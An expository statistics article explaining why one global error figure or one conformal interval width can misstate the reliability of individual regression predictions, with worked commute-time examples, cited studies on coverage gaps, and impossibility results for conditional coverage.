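# Estimating the error of individual predictions in regression: why one interval width misleads about local reliability

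## Global error, pointwise error and the parts of an error

Regression predicts a quantity from other quantities, such as the price of a flat from its size and district, or blood pressure from the optical sensor in a smartwatch. An analyst fits a model to past cases with known inputs and outcomes, then applies it to inputs whose outcomes are not yet known. The predictions will be off by some amount, and a model normally comes with one figure for how far off it tends to be. That figure may be of little use to someone who acts on a single prediction. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026) write in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* that if a diagnosis rests on one prediction, what matters is whether the uncertainty of that prediction is reliable, not the average reliability over a test set.

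Suppose a model predicts the length of a commute, and on four mornings the true time minus the predicted time is 1, −1, 3 and −7 minutes. Statisticians call such a difference a residual, although strictly the term applies only to cases used to fit the model. The plain average is −1 minute because positive and negative differences partly cancel. The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the signs and averages 1, 1, 3 and 7 to get 3 minutes. The root mean squared error (RMSE) averages the squared differences to get 15, then takes the square root to get about 3.9 minutes. As Hodson (2022) points out in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, taking the root returns the figure to the units of the outcome.

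Large errors count for more in the RMSE than in the MAE. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a paper on ocean forecasts, shows that the squared RMSE equals the squared MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors (their average squared distance from their average). For the four commutes, 15 = 9 + 6. The RMSE can therefore never be smaller than the MAE, and the gap between them grows as the error sizes become more uneven. Even with both measures, we can't tell which mornings had the large errors.

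Statisticians have argued for about two centuries over whether to prefer the RMSE or the MAE. Hodson argues that each suits a different distribution of errors. The RMSE suits the normal distribution (the bell curve), and the MAE suits the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. Both justifications also assume that the errors are independent and identically distributed. This is a strong assumption, because it implies that predictions for six in the morning and half past eight have errors of the same typical size.

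### Three quantities under one name

Suppose drives starting at 6:00 take 30 minutes on average, varying a little from day to day, and the model predicts 31.5 minutes. "The error" could then mean at least three different quantities.

The *realised error* is the true length of one particular drive minus the prediction. If Tuesday's drive takes 29 minutes, the realised error is −2.5 minutes. It depends on traffic lights and other drivers, so it is a random draw, and even someone with perfect knowledge of how long 6:00 drives take in general could not know it beforehand.

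The *pointwise error* belongs to the input and not to the day. It is the expected size of the error at 6:00: the average over all the outcomes a 6:00 drive could have, with the model held fixed. For an input $x$, an outcome $Y$ and a prediction $\hat f(x)$, its squared version is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2 \mid X=x\big],$$

and the square root of this is in minutes again. The literature has other names for it. *A Unified Framework for Random Forest Prediction Error Estimation* (2019) uses "conditional mean squared prediction error" and treats it as one summary of a larger object, the whole distribution of errors at $x$, which also has a typical direction (the conditional bias) and quantiles. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, call the expected error at a given point the "pointwise risk".

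The *global error level* is the average of the pointwise error over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. The MAE is exactly this average, while the RMSE is the square root of the average pointwise squared error. Computing either on a test set gives an estimate of the global level. Because of the weighting, the global level depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the model. If a driver starts leaving at 6:00 more often, the RMSE will change even though the model and the road have not.

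A single realised error is a poor estimate of the pointwise error. If the expected error for 6:00 drives is two or three minutes, one drive may come within ten seconds of the prediction and the next may miss it by six minutes, and neither result is much evidence about 6:00 drives in general.

### Noise and model error

Part of the pointwise error comes from the road and part from the model, and with squared errors the two parts add up exactly. Write $\mu(x)$ for the true conditional mean, the average outcome at $x$, which for the 6:00 drive is 30 minutes. Adding and subtracting it splits the error in two:

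$$Y-\hat f(x) = \big(Y-\mu(x)\big) + \big(\mu(x)-\hat f(x)\big).$$

Squaring gives

$$\big(Y-\mu(x)\big)^2 + \big(\mu(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2 + 2\big(Y-\mu(x)\big)\big(\mu(x)-\hat f(x)\big).$$

Now average over the outcomes possible at $x$. The average of $(Y-\mu(x))^2$ is, by definition, the variance of the outcome at $x$; call it $\sigma^2(x)$. The gap $\mu(x)-\hat f(x)$ is a fixed number once the input and the model are fixed, so averaging leaves its square alone. In the cross product the gap comes out in front as a constant, and what remains is the average of $Y-\mu(x)$, which is zero because deviations from an average always cancel. Hence

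$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2 \mid X=x\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(\mu(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2.$$

The variance $\sigma^2(x)$ measures the *noise*, the error that would remain even if the model predicted the true conditional mean. The gap between the model's prediction and that mean is the *model error*. EPFL's *Error decomposition* states the identity in this form, for a fixed model at one input, and calls the parts irreducible and reducible. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) follows the same steps but also averages over inputs and training samples, and calls the parts irreducible error and learning error.

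If the 6:00 drives have a noise variance of 4 (a standard deviation, the root of the variance, of 2 minutes) and the prediction is 1.5 minutes from the true mean, the expected squared error is 4 + 1.5² = 6.25, and its root is 2.5 minutes. A perfect model would still have an expected squared error of 4, so removing all the model error improves the typical error only from 2.5 minutes to 2. EPFL warns that a reported test error below the floor set by the noise points to luck on a small test set or to a leak of information.

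Expected absolute error is not the sum of a noise part and a gap part. If the noise in the example is normal, the noise alone would give an expected absolute error of about 1.6 minutes and the gap alone 1.5, but together they give about 2.0. Fishkov and colleagues obtain an additive split for a family of penalties called proper scoring rules, which are lowest on average when the forecast matches the true distribution of outcomes. For squared error, which belongs to this family, what they call the "Bayes risk" is the noise variance and the "excess risk" is the squared gap.

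More data can reduce only part of the model error. If the model were refitted on many training sets of the same size, the expected squared gap between fit and truth would split into the squared distance between the average fit and the truth (squared bias) and the scatter of the fits around their average (variance). In EPFL's examples, a straight line fitted to curved data has a bias that more data will not remove, while a polynomial of degree ten fitted to twenty points has a high variance that more data will reduce. A better-shaped model removes bias, but neither it nor more data reduces the noise. This is the usual reason for distinguishing aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the size or direction of the model error. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro,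 2023) states that no number of training samples lowers aleatoric uncertainty.

Noise is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. A commute model that has only the hour of departure must treat the effects of rain and roadworks as noise, but one that also has a weather feed can account for rain. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) states that the variance of the outcome given the observed features is a lower bound on the expected squared error, and that leaving features out raises this bound. The paper classifies the extra variance from missing features as epistemic, whereas de Jong and colleagues hold that using fewer features trades epistemic for aleatoric uncertainty from the model's point of view. Their usage fits the identity above, where noise is the variation that remains once the model's inputs are fixed.

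### Noise that changes with the input

Many textbook versions of the identity use a constant $\sigma^2$ instead of the $\sigma^2(x)$ in the formula above. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon derive it that way, with noise that is independent of the input, and note that this is a real assumption. The derivation does not need it, because it treats each input separately.

Noise is *homoscedastic* if its level is the same for every input and *heteroscedastic* if its level changes with the input. Commute times are an everyday example of heteroscedastic noise. At 6:00 the road is empty and the drive varies by a couple of minutes. At 8:30 the same drive may take 40 minutes or 65, depending on a broken-down lorry or a school holiday. If the noise at 8:30 has a standard deviation of 10 minutes and the model is again 1.5 minutes off the true mean, the expected squared error is 102.25 and its root is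 10.1 minutes, compared with 2.5 minutes at 6:00. For a driver who leaves equally often at both times, the average of 6.25 and 102.25 is 54.25, so the RMSE is about 7.4 minutes, which is too high for the 6:00 drive and too low for the 8:30 drive.

Such cases are also common outside traffic. Hodson notes that models of river flow from rainfall typically have heteroscedastic errors. Predicting the logarithm of the flow can make the spread of the errors more even, but the logarithm is undefined when the river is dry. The usual fix, replacing zeros with a small positive number, fails when zeros are frequent.

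Pointwise error can also vary when the noise is the same everywhere, because the model error varies. A model trained on hundreds of drives at 8:30 and two at midnight may be far off at midnight, even if travel times vary little at that hour.

### A range for the mean and a range for the next outcome

Software often reports a range instead of a typical error, and two kinds are easy to confuse. A *confidence interval* for the mean is a range for $\mu(x)$, the average outcome at $x$. A *prediction interval* is a range for the next single outcome at $x$. According to UT Austin's *Using Statistics*, the confidence interval reflects uncertainty in the estimate of $\mu(x)$, while the prediction interval must also account for the variability of the outcomes themselves.

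Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction* works through a straight-line model of skin cancer deaths against latitude in 49 American states. At 40 degrees north the model predicts 150 deaths per 10 million people. The 95% confidence interval for the average over all places at that latitude runs from 144.6 to 155.6, and the 95% prediction interval for one such place from 111.2 to 188.9, seven times as wide. The estimated variance behind the prediction interval is

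$$\text{MSE} + \text{MSE}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\right),$$

where MSE is the mean squared residual (with a small correction), $n$ the number of cases and $\bar x$ the average input. The bracketed part concerns the position of the line and is all that the confidence interval contains. At the average input it shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The leading MSE estimates the noise and does not.

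The second row of the same example is for 28 degrees north, at the edge of the data. The confidence interval there is 29.9 wide instead of 11, but the prediction interval grows only from about 78 to about 82. Nearly all of the prediction interval's width comes from the noise term, which is the same at every latitude because the formula assumes equal error variances. The formula also assumes normally distributed errors, and Penn State warns that the prediction interval depends strongly on that condition.

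### Split conformal prediction

A more recent method does without the normal distribution, and indeed without any assumed form for the distribution. The obvious shortcut would be to collect the model's absolute residuals on its own training data, find the value that 90% of them stay below, and use it as a margin. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, explain why this "can grossly undercover": a model fits its training data better than it fits new data, so those residuals are too small. *Split conformal prediction* uses errors on data that played no part in the fitting. For a stated probability of $1-\alpha$, say 90%, the steps are these:

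1. Divide the data at random into two parts, for instance halves.
2. Fit the model on one part.
3. For each of the $m$ cases in the held-out part, compute the absolute error $|Y_i-\hat f(X_i)|$.
4. Sort these errors and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. Call it $d$.
5. For any new input $x$, report the interval from $\hat f(x)-d$ to $\hat f(x)+d$.

The $m+1$ corrects the rank by counting the new case along with the held-out ones. With 100 held-out drives, the plain 90% point is the 90th smallest error. A new drive brings the total to 101 errors. If the order of the cases carries no information (statisticians call such data exchangeable), the new error is equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks. It falls within the 90 smallest with probability 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of the target. The rule in step 4 picks the 91st smallest held-out error instead,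 which raises the probability to 91/101, or 90.1%. When the held-out set is too small, $k$ exceeds $m$ and the interval is infinite. A 95% interval needs at least 19 held-out cases to be finite.

Lei and colleagues prove that the resulting interval contains the new outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and, barring ties among the errors, at most $1-\alpha+1/(m+1)$. Neither bound requires the model to be accurate. An inaccurate model has large held-out errors and so gets wide intervals.

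The width is the same for every input because the margin $d$ comes from one pooled list of errors, before any new input arrives. The new $x$ affects only the centre of the interval. If $d$ is 12 minutes, the 6:00 drive and the 8:30 drive both get a range of 24 minutes. Harris and colleagues call this constant width an undesirable property of the basic method. Variants that first divide each error by a local estimate of its size produce intervals of varying width.

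What the proof guarantees is *marginal coverage*. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, define it, for an interval $\hat C(x)$ built from the training data, as

$$\mathbb{P}\{Y\in \hat C(X)\}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha,$$

where the new input $X$ and its outcome $Y$ are both random. *Conditional coverage* fixes the input:

$$\mathbb{P}\{Y\in \hat C(X)\mid X=x\}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha \quad\text{for almost every } x.$$

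The same definition applies to a group of inputs as well as to a single $x$. In their example, a doctor gives each patient a range for the drop in blood pressure after treatment. With 95% marginal coverage, the ranges are right for 95% of patients overall, but marginal coverage doesn't determine which patients get the wrong ranges. If patients under 25 make up 5% of the clinic, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else. Conditional coverage would rule this out, but without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee it at every input with intervals of finite expected length.

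## What a single interval width hides

The argument for estimating pointwise error as well as a global error level is that a model's errors are larger at some inputs than at others, and people mostly act on one prediction at a time. An error figure averaged over all inputs can therefore lead them to act wrongly on a particular input. Each step of this argument holds in some situations and fails in others. An artificial example with known noise shows the consequences when all the steps hold.

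### Quiet and noisy inputs

Suppose a model predicts the true conditional mean at every input, so its errors are pure noise. The noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 minute at 90% of inputs (the quiet ones) and 3 minutes at the other 10% (the noisy ones). An analyst with plenty of held-out data uses split conformal prediction to get 90% intervals, all with the same half-width $d$.

Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The interval then contains the outcome with probability $2\Phi(d)-1$ at a quiet input and $2\Phi(d/3)-1$ at a noisy one. For 90% marginal coverage, $d$ has to solve

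$$0.9\,\big(2\Phi(d)-1\big)+0.1\,\big(2\Phi(d/3)-1\big)=0.9.$$

The solution is a half-width of about 1.93 minutes. The resulting "90%" intervals cover about 95% of outcomes at quiet inputs and about 48% at noisy ones. To get 90% coverage in each group, the half-width would need to be 1.64 minutes at quiet inputs and 4.93 minutes at noisy ones. The single width is therefore about a sixth too wide for the quiet inputs and less than two fifths of what the noisy inputs need.

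In 1,000 predictions, the 900 quiet inputs produce about 48 misses and the 100 noisy inputs about 52. The total of 100 is within the guarantee, so an auditor who checks only the overall rate will find nothing wrong. The RMSE is $\sqrt{0.9\times 1+0.1\times 9}$, or 1.34 minutes, which fits neither group, as with the two commutes.

The result depends heavily on how common the noisy inputs are:

| Noisy share of inputs | Single half-width | Coverage at quiet inputs | Coverage at noisy inputs | Average half-width if each group has its own |
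|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.67 | 90.5% | 42.2% | 1.68 |
| 10% | 1.93 | 94.7% | 48.0% | 1.97 |
| 50% | 3.85 | over 99.9% | 80.0% | 3.29 |
| 90% | 4.78 | over 99.9% | 88.9% | 4.61 |

When half the inputs are noisy, the half-width doubles to 3.85. Coverage at noisy inputs rises to 80%, but the intervals at quiet inputs are now more than twice as wide as necessary. Coverage at noisy inputs is worst when they are rare, because they then contribute few errors to the pooled list and have little influence on the width.

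As the last column shows, fitting intervals to each group makes them narrower on average than a single width when half the inputs are noisy (3.29 against 3.85). When only 10% are noisy, the fitted intervals are slightly wider on average (1.97 against 1.93), because the single width is too narrow to cover the noisy inputs as often as it should.

*Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2023) illustrates the same effect with two groups of points that follow the same trend but have noise standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. Intervals of one width contain 80% of all the points, as intended, but they contain every point in the quieter group and only 60% of those in the noisier one. If the groups were equal in size and the noise were normal, a half-width of about 0.42 would produce this result, whereas 80% coverage within each group would require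 0.13 for the quieter group and 0.64 for the noisier one. Dewolf and colleagues observe that a method can reach its stated coverage by covering the easy cases, which are often more abundant, although the difficult cases usually matter most.

### How much errors differ on real data

The example assumes a threefold difference in noise, and real differences may be smaller. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured a real difference in *With Malice Towards None*, using the 2016 Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which records Americans' use of health care. After dropping incomplete records, they had 15,656 people, 9,640 non-white and 6,016 white. A neural network predicted a score for each person's use of care, such as visits to a doctor or hospital, from features like age, health status and type of insurance. Because a few people have very high scores, the network predicted the logarithm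 of one plus the score.

The experiment used 40 random splits of the data. Each split held out 20% of people for testing, used half of the rest to fit the network, and used the other half to set the length of 90% intervals. The same network was used to set the length in two ways, once from everyone's pooled errors and once separately for each group.

| Errors used to set the length | Group | Coverage | Length |
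|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Non-white | 92.0% | 2.907 |
| Pooled | White | 87.1% | 2.907 |
| Own group | Non-white | 90.4% | 2.738 |
| Own group | White | 90.2% | 3.150 |

White people's use of care was harder to predict, and the pooled length hid this. On the original scale, a length of 3.150 means one plus the score is about 23 times as large at the top of the interval as at the bottom, compared with 18 times for the pooled length. Romano and colleagues argue that decision makers should see such differences, since a long interval shows the model's prediction for a person is imprecise and may prompt someone to collect better data.

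The gap in coverage is only five percentage points because the two groups' interval lengths differ by about 15% rather than threefold. Race is also a crude way to sort people by how predictable they are. Each group probably contains people whose use of care is nearly constant and others whose use swings from year to year, and equal coverage between the groups would not show how the misses are distributed within each one. The network's prediction was at or above the true value for 51% of non-white people but only 45% of white people, which suggests that some of the difference between the groups is model error rather than noise.

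Sorting cases by the size of the prediction reveals larger gaps in coverage. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (Boruah, 2026) did this for five datasets, with 50 random splits each. For California house values, 90% intervals of one width covered 90.0% of outcomes overall, but 98.1% in the quarter with the lowest predictions, 94.6% and 87.9% in the next two quarters, and 79.2% in the quarter with the highest. For the critical temperature of superconductors, coverage was lowest in the third quarter, at 77.8%, so the highest predictions are not always the least reliable.

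Some of this unevenness is luck. Even if coverage were equal in all four quarters, the lowest of the four measured percentages would tend to fall below the true rate, and more so in small samples. Boruah estimated the size of this effect by simulation. In the California data, chance explains 1.0 of the 10.8 points by which the worst quarter fell short. In a dataset of only 437 steel specimens, with about 22 test cases per quarter, it explains 6.5 of 17.7 points. On four of the five datasets, all but concrete strength, the shortfall in most splits was larger than chance would plausibly produce. Other data also suggest that the unevenness is not all luck. Berthier, Shokry and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction*, found that setting widths from nearby cases reduced the gaps in coverage between regions on all ten of their benchmarks.

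As the skin cancer example showed, errors differ a little across inputs even when the noise is the same for all of them. The bracketed term in that example's formula is the input's leverage, which *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses to set interval widths. These differences matter when they are large enough to change what someone does, and few people would act differently because of the 5% increase in typical error that comes with a leverage of 0.1.

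### When the spread changes the decision

The textbook rule for acting under uncertainty is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) takes this expectation over the outcomes possible at the given input, not over the whole population. This supports the claim that people need information about the case in front of them, but they don't always need to know the spread of possible outcomes. If the loss is the squared distance between a guess and the outcome, the best guess is the conditional mean, however uncertain the outcome, so someone who only has to report a single number can ignore the error estimate.

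The spread matters when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. A driver who accepts being late on 5% of days might allow enough time for the upper end of a 90% interval, expecting half the misses to be on the late side. With the single half-width of 1.93 minutes, the driver is late on 2.7% of quiet days and 26% of noisy ones.

It also matters when there is a safer alternative to acting on the prediction. Wang and Dobriban derive a bound on the expected loss of an action, given an interval that misses with probability at most $\alpha$ at the input in question:

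$$\ell_{\text{in}}+\alpha\,\max(\ell_{\text{out}}-\ell_{\text{in}},\,0).$$

Here $\ell_{\text{in}}$ is the worst loss if the outcome falls inside the interval and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ the worst loss if it falls outside. Suppose these are 10 and 100, and a safe alternative always has a loss of 30. With the stated miss rate of 10%, the bound on expected loss is 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 19, so acting on the prediction looks better than the alternative. At a quiet input, the true miss rate is about 5% and the bound is about 15, so acting on the prediction is the right choice. At a noisy input, the true miss rate is 52% and the bound is about 57, so someone who wants to guard against the worst case should take the safe alternative, even though the single interval's stated miss rate favors acting on the prediction.

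A small change in the costs removes the problem. If the alternative cost 60, acting on the prediction would be better for both kinds of input, and if it cost 12, the alternative would be better for both. An average leads to the wrong decision only if the point at which the better choice changes lies between the error levels of different inputs. Wang and Dobriban derive their rule for intervals with conditional coverage but apply it to intervals with only marginal coverage, and they still report fewer critical mistakes than with competing rules. Such a rule can therefore be useful even when local information is imperfect.

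For steel, a single interval width may well be too narrow where accuracy matters most. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (Boruah, 2026) reports that 90% intervals of one width covered 91.8% of test specimens overall but 75.8% of those in the quarter with the highest predicted fatigue strength, which is the stress that a part can survive under repeated loading. According to the paper, design margins are tightest for high-strength steel, so an engineer who sets a margin from the single interval would be relying on it where it fails most often.

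A low average error also does little to limit the error at any one input. With an RMSE of 1.34 minutes, a group that makes up 1% of inputs could have an RMSE of up to 13.4 minutes. El-Yaniv and Wiener draw the same distinction for model error in *Pointwise Tracking the Optimal Regression Function*. They call closeness to the best available predictor at each input a "considerably stronger property than risk, which only refers to average performance", and their method achieves it by declining to predict at some inputs.

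### When the single figure is enough

The single interval's guarantee is true as stated, and nine in ten of the intervals in the running example do contain the outcome. The guarantee is also robust. In simulations, Lei and colleagues fitted a straight line to a curved relationship with very heavy-tailed noise, using only 100 cases. Split conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 89.8% of outcomes. The classical formula, which assumes a correct model and normal noise, covered 93.3% with wider intervals. In another simulation, where the noise level changed with the input, split conformal coverage was still 89.6%.

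Marginal coverage is the relevant guarantee for some purposes. Wang and Dobriban cite a 2025 result by Kiyani and colleagues on decision makers who care only about how well they do in a stated share of cases, such as 90%, and not how badly they do in the rest. Under marginal coverage, the optimal choice for them is the action whose worst outcome within the interval is best.

A single width also needs no further estimation, whereas a local error scale is itself an estimate and can be wrong. If the noise is constant, a local scale has no benefit, and Lei and colleagues note that it generally makes intervals longer because the estimated scale adds variability. Using separate widths for groups can also make intervals longer. In the steel study, each quarter had only about 22 held-out cases from which to set its width, so the rule for choosing the rank picked the 21st smallest error, roughly the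 95% point instead of the 90% point. Average width was 12% greater than with the single width, and Boruah's later five-dataset paper attributes the whole increase to the more cautious rank.

The single figure is also useful for decisions about totals. If errors are independent and average zero, their variances add, so the total error over $n$ cases has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$ times the RMSE. For 1,000 inputs with the original mix of quiet and noisy, that is about 42 minutes, regardless of which inputs are noisy. A dispatcher could use this estimate to plan a month's fuel for a fleet of vans.

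The argument depends on the errors cancelling. If the model also predicted 0.1 minutes too low at every input, the RMSE would hardly change, but the predicted total over 1,000 cases would be 100 minutes too low. The argument also depends on the mix of inputs. If half the inputs became noisy, the standard deviation of the total would rise from 42 to 71 minutes, and the coverage of the old intervals would fall from 90% to 71%. *CLEAR* (2025) notes that marginal guarantees depend on the distribution of inputs. Conditional coverage still holds when that distribution changes, provided the distribution of outcomes at each input stays the same.

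In *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models*, Duma, Lamminpää and colleagues (2025) generated outcomes from a real satellite image, with noise that varied with the input. They used separate regions of the image to fit the model, set the intervals and test them. Intervals of one width with a target of 95% covered 90.2% of test outcomes, while their locally varying intervals covered 95.2% and were about 12% wider on average. They attribute the shortfall to the single width. But a single width would still have reached about 95% overall if the regions used to set and test the intervals had been alike, so the difference between those regions is probably part of the cause.

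Where the errors fall can matter even when estimating a quantity that describes a whole population. Cao (2026), in *When Prediction Error Is Not Enough*, simulated the estimation of a causal effect, such as the effect of a dose on an outcome. The method predicts both dose and outcome from background characteristics, then relates the residuals of one to the residuals of the other. One type of model had the lowest average error for both predictions, yet its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 55% of the time. Its errors in the two predictions tended to occur at the same inputs, which biased the estimate. A different model, fitted so that no case helped to predict itself, had larger average errors, but its intervals contained the true effect 93% of the time.

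Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, tested the benefit of knowing the error variances when the global error level stays fixed. They studied prediction-powered inference, which estimates a population quantity from a small sample with known outcomes and a large one with only predicted outcomes. Their simulation estimated the slopes of a linear regression from 3,000 known outcomes and 10,000 predicted ones. Every prediction was 2 units too low on average, with random error around that. The mean squared error was always 5, with 4 from the bias and 1 from the average error variance. The researchers changed how that variance was divided among the predictions. At one extreme, all predictions had an error standard deviation of 1. At the other, half had 1.40 and half had 0.19.

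No global figure for bias or squared error could distinguish these situations. When all the variances were equal, the method that used them did about as well as a method that used only the point predictions. As the variances grew more unequal, its efficiency advantage increased because it could give more weight to the accurate predictions. Applying the paper's formula for the smallest attainable variance to the most unequal case suggests confidence intervals about 8% shorter than with point predictions alone. That gain is modest for a sevenfold difference in error size, but it occurs even in a problem about a population, where a single figure might be expected to be enough.

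Whether a global error level is enough depends on the use as well as on the model. A health insurer budgeting for thousands of patients can rely on it as long as the errors roughly cancel and next year's patients resemble this year's. A doctor using the same model to decide whether one patient needs a second test can rely on it only if the noise is nearly constant, or if the decision would be the same at any plausible error size.

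## What can and cannot be known about the error at one point

Conditional coverage would let a doctor rely on the interval for an individual patient, where a single width can mislead. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that any method guaranteeing such coverage without assumptions about the distribution gives useless intervals. The proof builds on a lemma by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman.

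The theorem applies to inputs that are not atoms. An atom is an input value with positive probability. If a driver only ever leaves at exactly 6:00 or exactly 8:30, both times are atoms, and with enough past drives an analyst can run split conformal prediction on each time separately. If departure times vary continuously, every exact time has probability zero, and no past drive left at exactly the same moment as the next one. In that case, a method with conditional coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ under every possible distribution must return a set of infinite length with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at almost every input. The expected length is therefore infinite, which is how Barber and colleagues state the result.

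### A region the data never reached

An analyst has records of 1,000 drives on a road where drives take between 25 and 70 minutes. Departures are spread evenly over three hours, and the analyst has a method that is claimed to give 90% coverage at every departure time. A second road could be identical, except that anyone who leaves within one particular hundredth of a second is held up at a level crossing and takes five hours. About one departure in a million falls in this window, so the chance that any of the 1,000 recorded drives did is about 0.1%. If none did, the records from the two roads look the same.

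On the second road, the interval for a departure in the window must contain five hours with a probability of at least 90%. But the method has only the records to go on, and in all but 0.1% of cases it would receive the same records on the first road. So on the first road too, the interval for that departure must contain five hours with a probability of at least 89.9%, even though no drive there ever takes so long. Shortening the window brings this figure as close to 90% as one likes. The argument works equally well for five days or five years, and for a window anywhere in the three hours. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the result in this form: for continuous inputs,

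$$\mathbb{P}\{y\in\hat C(x)\}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha\quad\text{for every input } x \text{ and every outcome } y,$$

where the randomness comes from the training data. The expected length of the interval at $x$ is the integral of this probability over all $y$, and adding up at least 0.9 along an infinite line gives infinity.

Barber and colleagues describe a method that meets the guarantee. It ignores the data, returning the whole number line with probability $1-\alpha$ and the empty set otherwise.

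Rounding the departure times doesn't remove the problem. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) extends the theorem to discrete inputs where each value is rare on the scale of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training cases. Rounding to the nearest second would still leave 10,800 possible departure times for 1,000 drives.

### Groups instead of single inputs

Barber and colleagues ask whether a weaker promise would be achievable. Perhaps the doctor's blood pressure ranges need not be right 95% of the time for every individual, as long as they are right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. In general, for a smallest group share $\delta$, the requirement is

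$$\mathbb{P}\{Y\in\hat C(X)\mid X\in G\}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha\quad\text{for every group } G \text{ with } \mathbb{P}\{X\in G\}\ge\delta.$$

With $\delta=1$ this is marginal coverage, and as $\delta$ shrinks to zero it becomes conditional coverage.

There is a simple way to meet it, which is to ask for marginal coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$ instead of $1-\alpha$. The proof takes one line. Call it a miss when the outcome falls outside the interval. Then for any group $G$ with a share of at least $\delta$,

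$$\alpha\delta\ \ge\ \mathbb{P}\{\text{miss}\}\ \ge\ \mathbb{P}\{\text{miss and } X\in G\}\ =\ \mathbb{P}\{X\in G\}\,\mathbb{P}\{\text{miss}\mid X\in G\}\ \ge\ \delta\,\mathbb{P}\{\text{miss}\mid X\in G\},$$

and dividing by $\delta$ leaves a miss rate of at most $\alpha$ within the group. For misses of 5% and groups of 10%, the doctor needs 99.5% intervals. Among 1,000 patients these miss about five, and even if all five belong to the same group of 100, that group's miss rate is 5%.

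Raising the marginal coverage widens the interval. With normal noise, a 99.5% interval is 43% wider than a 95% interval, and with the fatter tails of the Laplace distribution it is 77% wider. A split conformal interval also needs more data, with at least 199 held-out cases to be finite at 99.5%, up from 19 at 95%. In the earlier example, where 10% of inputs were noisy, 90% coverage in every group of at least a tenth of the inputs requires 99% marginal coverage. This raises the single half-width from 1.93 to 4.93 minutes, which is what the noisy inputs need for 90% coverage and three times what the quiet ones need.

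Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. Let $L(1-\alpha)$ be the shortest average length that intervals with marginal coverage $1-\alpha$ could have if the analyst knew the whole distribution. For continuous inputs, any method that keeps the promise for all groups has an expected length of at least

$$\inf_{0\le c\le 1}\ \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\,L(1-c\alpha\delta).$$

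The constant $c$ accounts for the trick of setting a higher coverage target and occasionally returning an empty set. The trick doesn't help with constant normal noise and the doctor's numbers, and the bound is the length of a 99.5% interval. In the quiet and noisy example, the bound is an average half-width of about 3.05 minutes, because the theorem allows the 99% intervals to vary in width. An analyst who knew which inputs were noisy would need only 1.97 minutes.

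The result is so discouraging because "every group" includes groups nobody would think of. When no two patients have the same features, any group of patients can be defined by its feature values. One such group is the tenth of patients with the most unusual responses to the drug, and without assumptions the doctor can't rule out that their features distinguish them from other patients. The intervals must therefore cover 95% of outcomes even in that tenth.

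The promise becomes useful again if the analyst limits the groups in advance. Men under 25, men aged 25 to 35 and so on can each have intervals based on their own held-out errors. Barber and colleagues also consider larger collections, such as all groups of patients within some distance of a given patient. Their results depend on the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can divide up in every possible way. For balls in a space of $d$ features it is $d+1$. If the dimension is at least $2n+2$, a slightly stronger version of the promise again requires intervals as wide as before. If it is far below $\delta m/\log^2 m$, where $m$ is the number of held-out cases, a modified split conformal method gives nearly the best intervals of its kind. With 10 features and groups of a tenth ($\delta = 0.1$), even 10,000 held-out cases are too few to meet this condition,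 because the dimension is 11 and the limit is about 12.

### Promises about most inputs

Another option is a guarantee for most inputs instead of all of them. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, derives one from Markov's inequality. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) If miss rates average at most $\alpha$ over all inputs, they can exceed $\alpha/\delta$ for at most a share $\delta$ of them. So for at least a share $1-\delta$ of inputs, coverage is at least $1-\alpha/\delta$:

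| Marginal coverage | Share of inputs in the guarantee | Coverage at those inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | at least 90% | at least 50% |
| 95% | at least 80% | at least 75% |
| 99% | at least 90% | at least 90% |
| 99% | at least 80% | at least 95% |

Coverage of 50% is poor for a 95% interval, and the bound doesn't identify which inputs have it. The bound is also loose. In the quiet and noisy example, it allows up to 19% of inputs to have coverage of 48% or less, when the true share is 10%.

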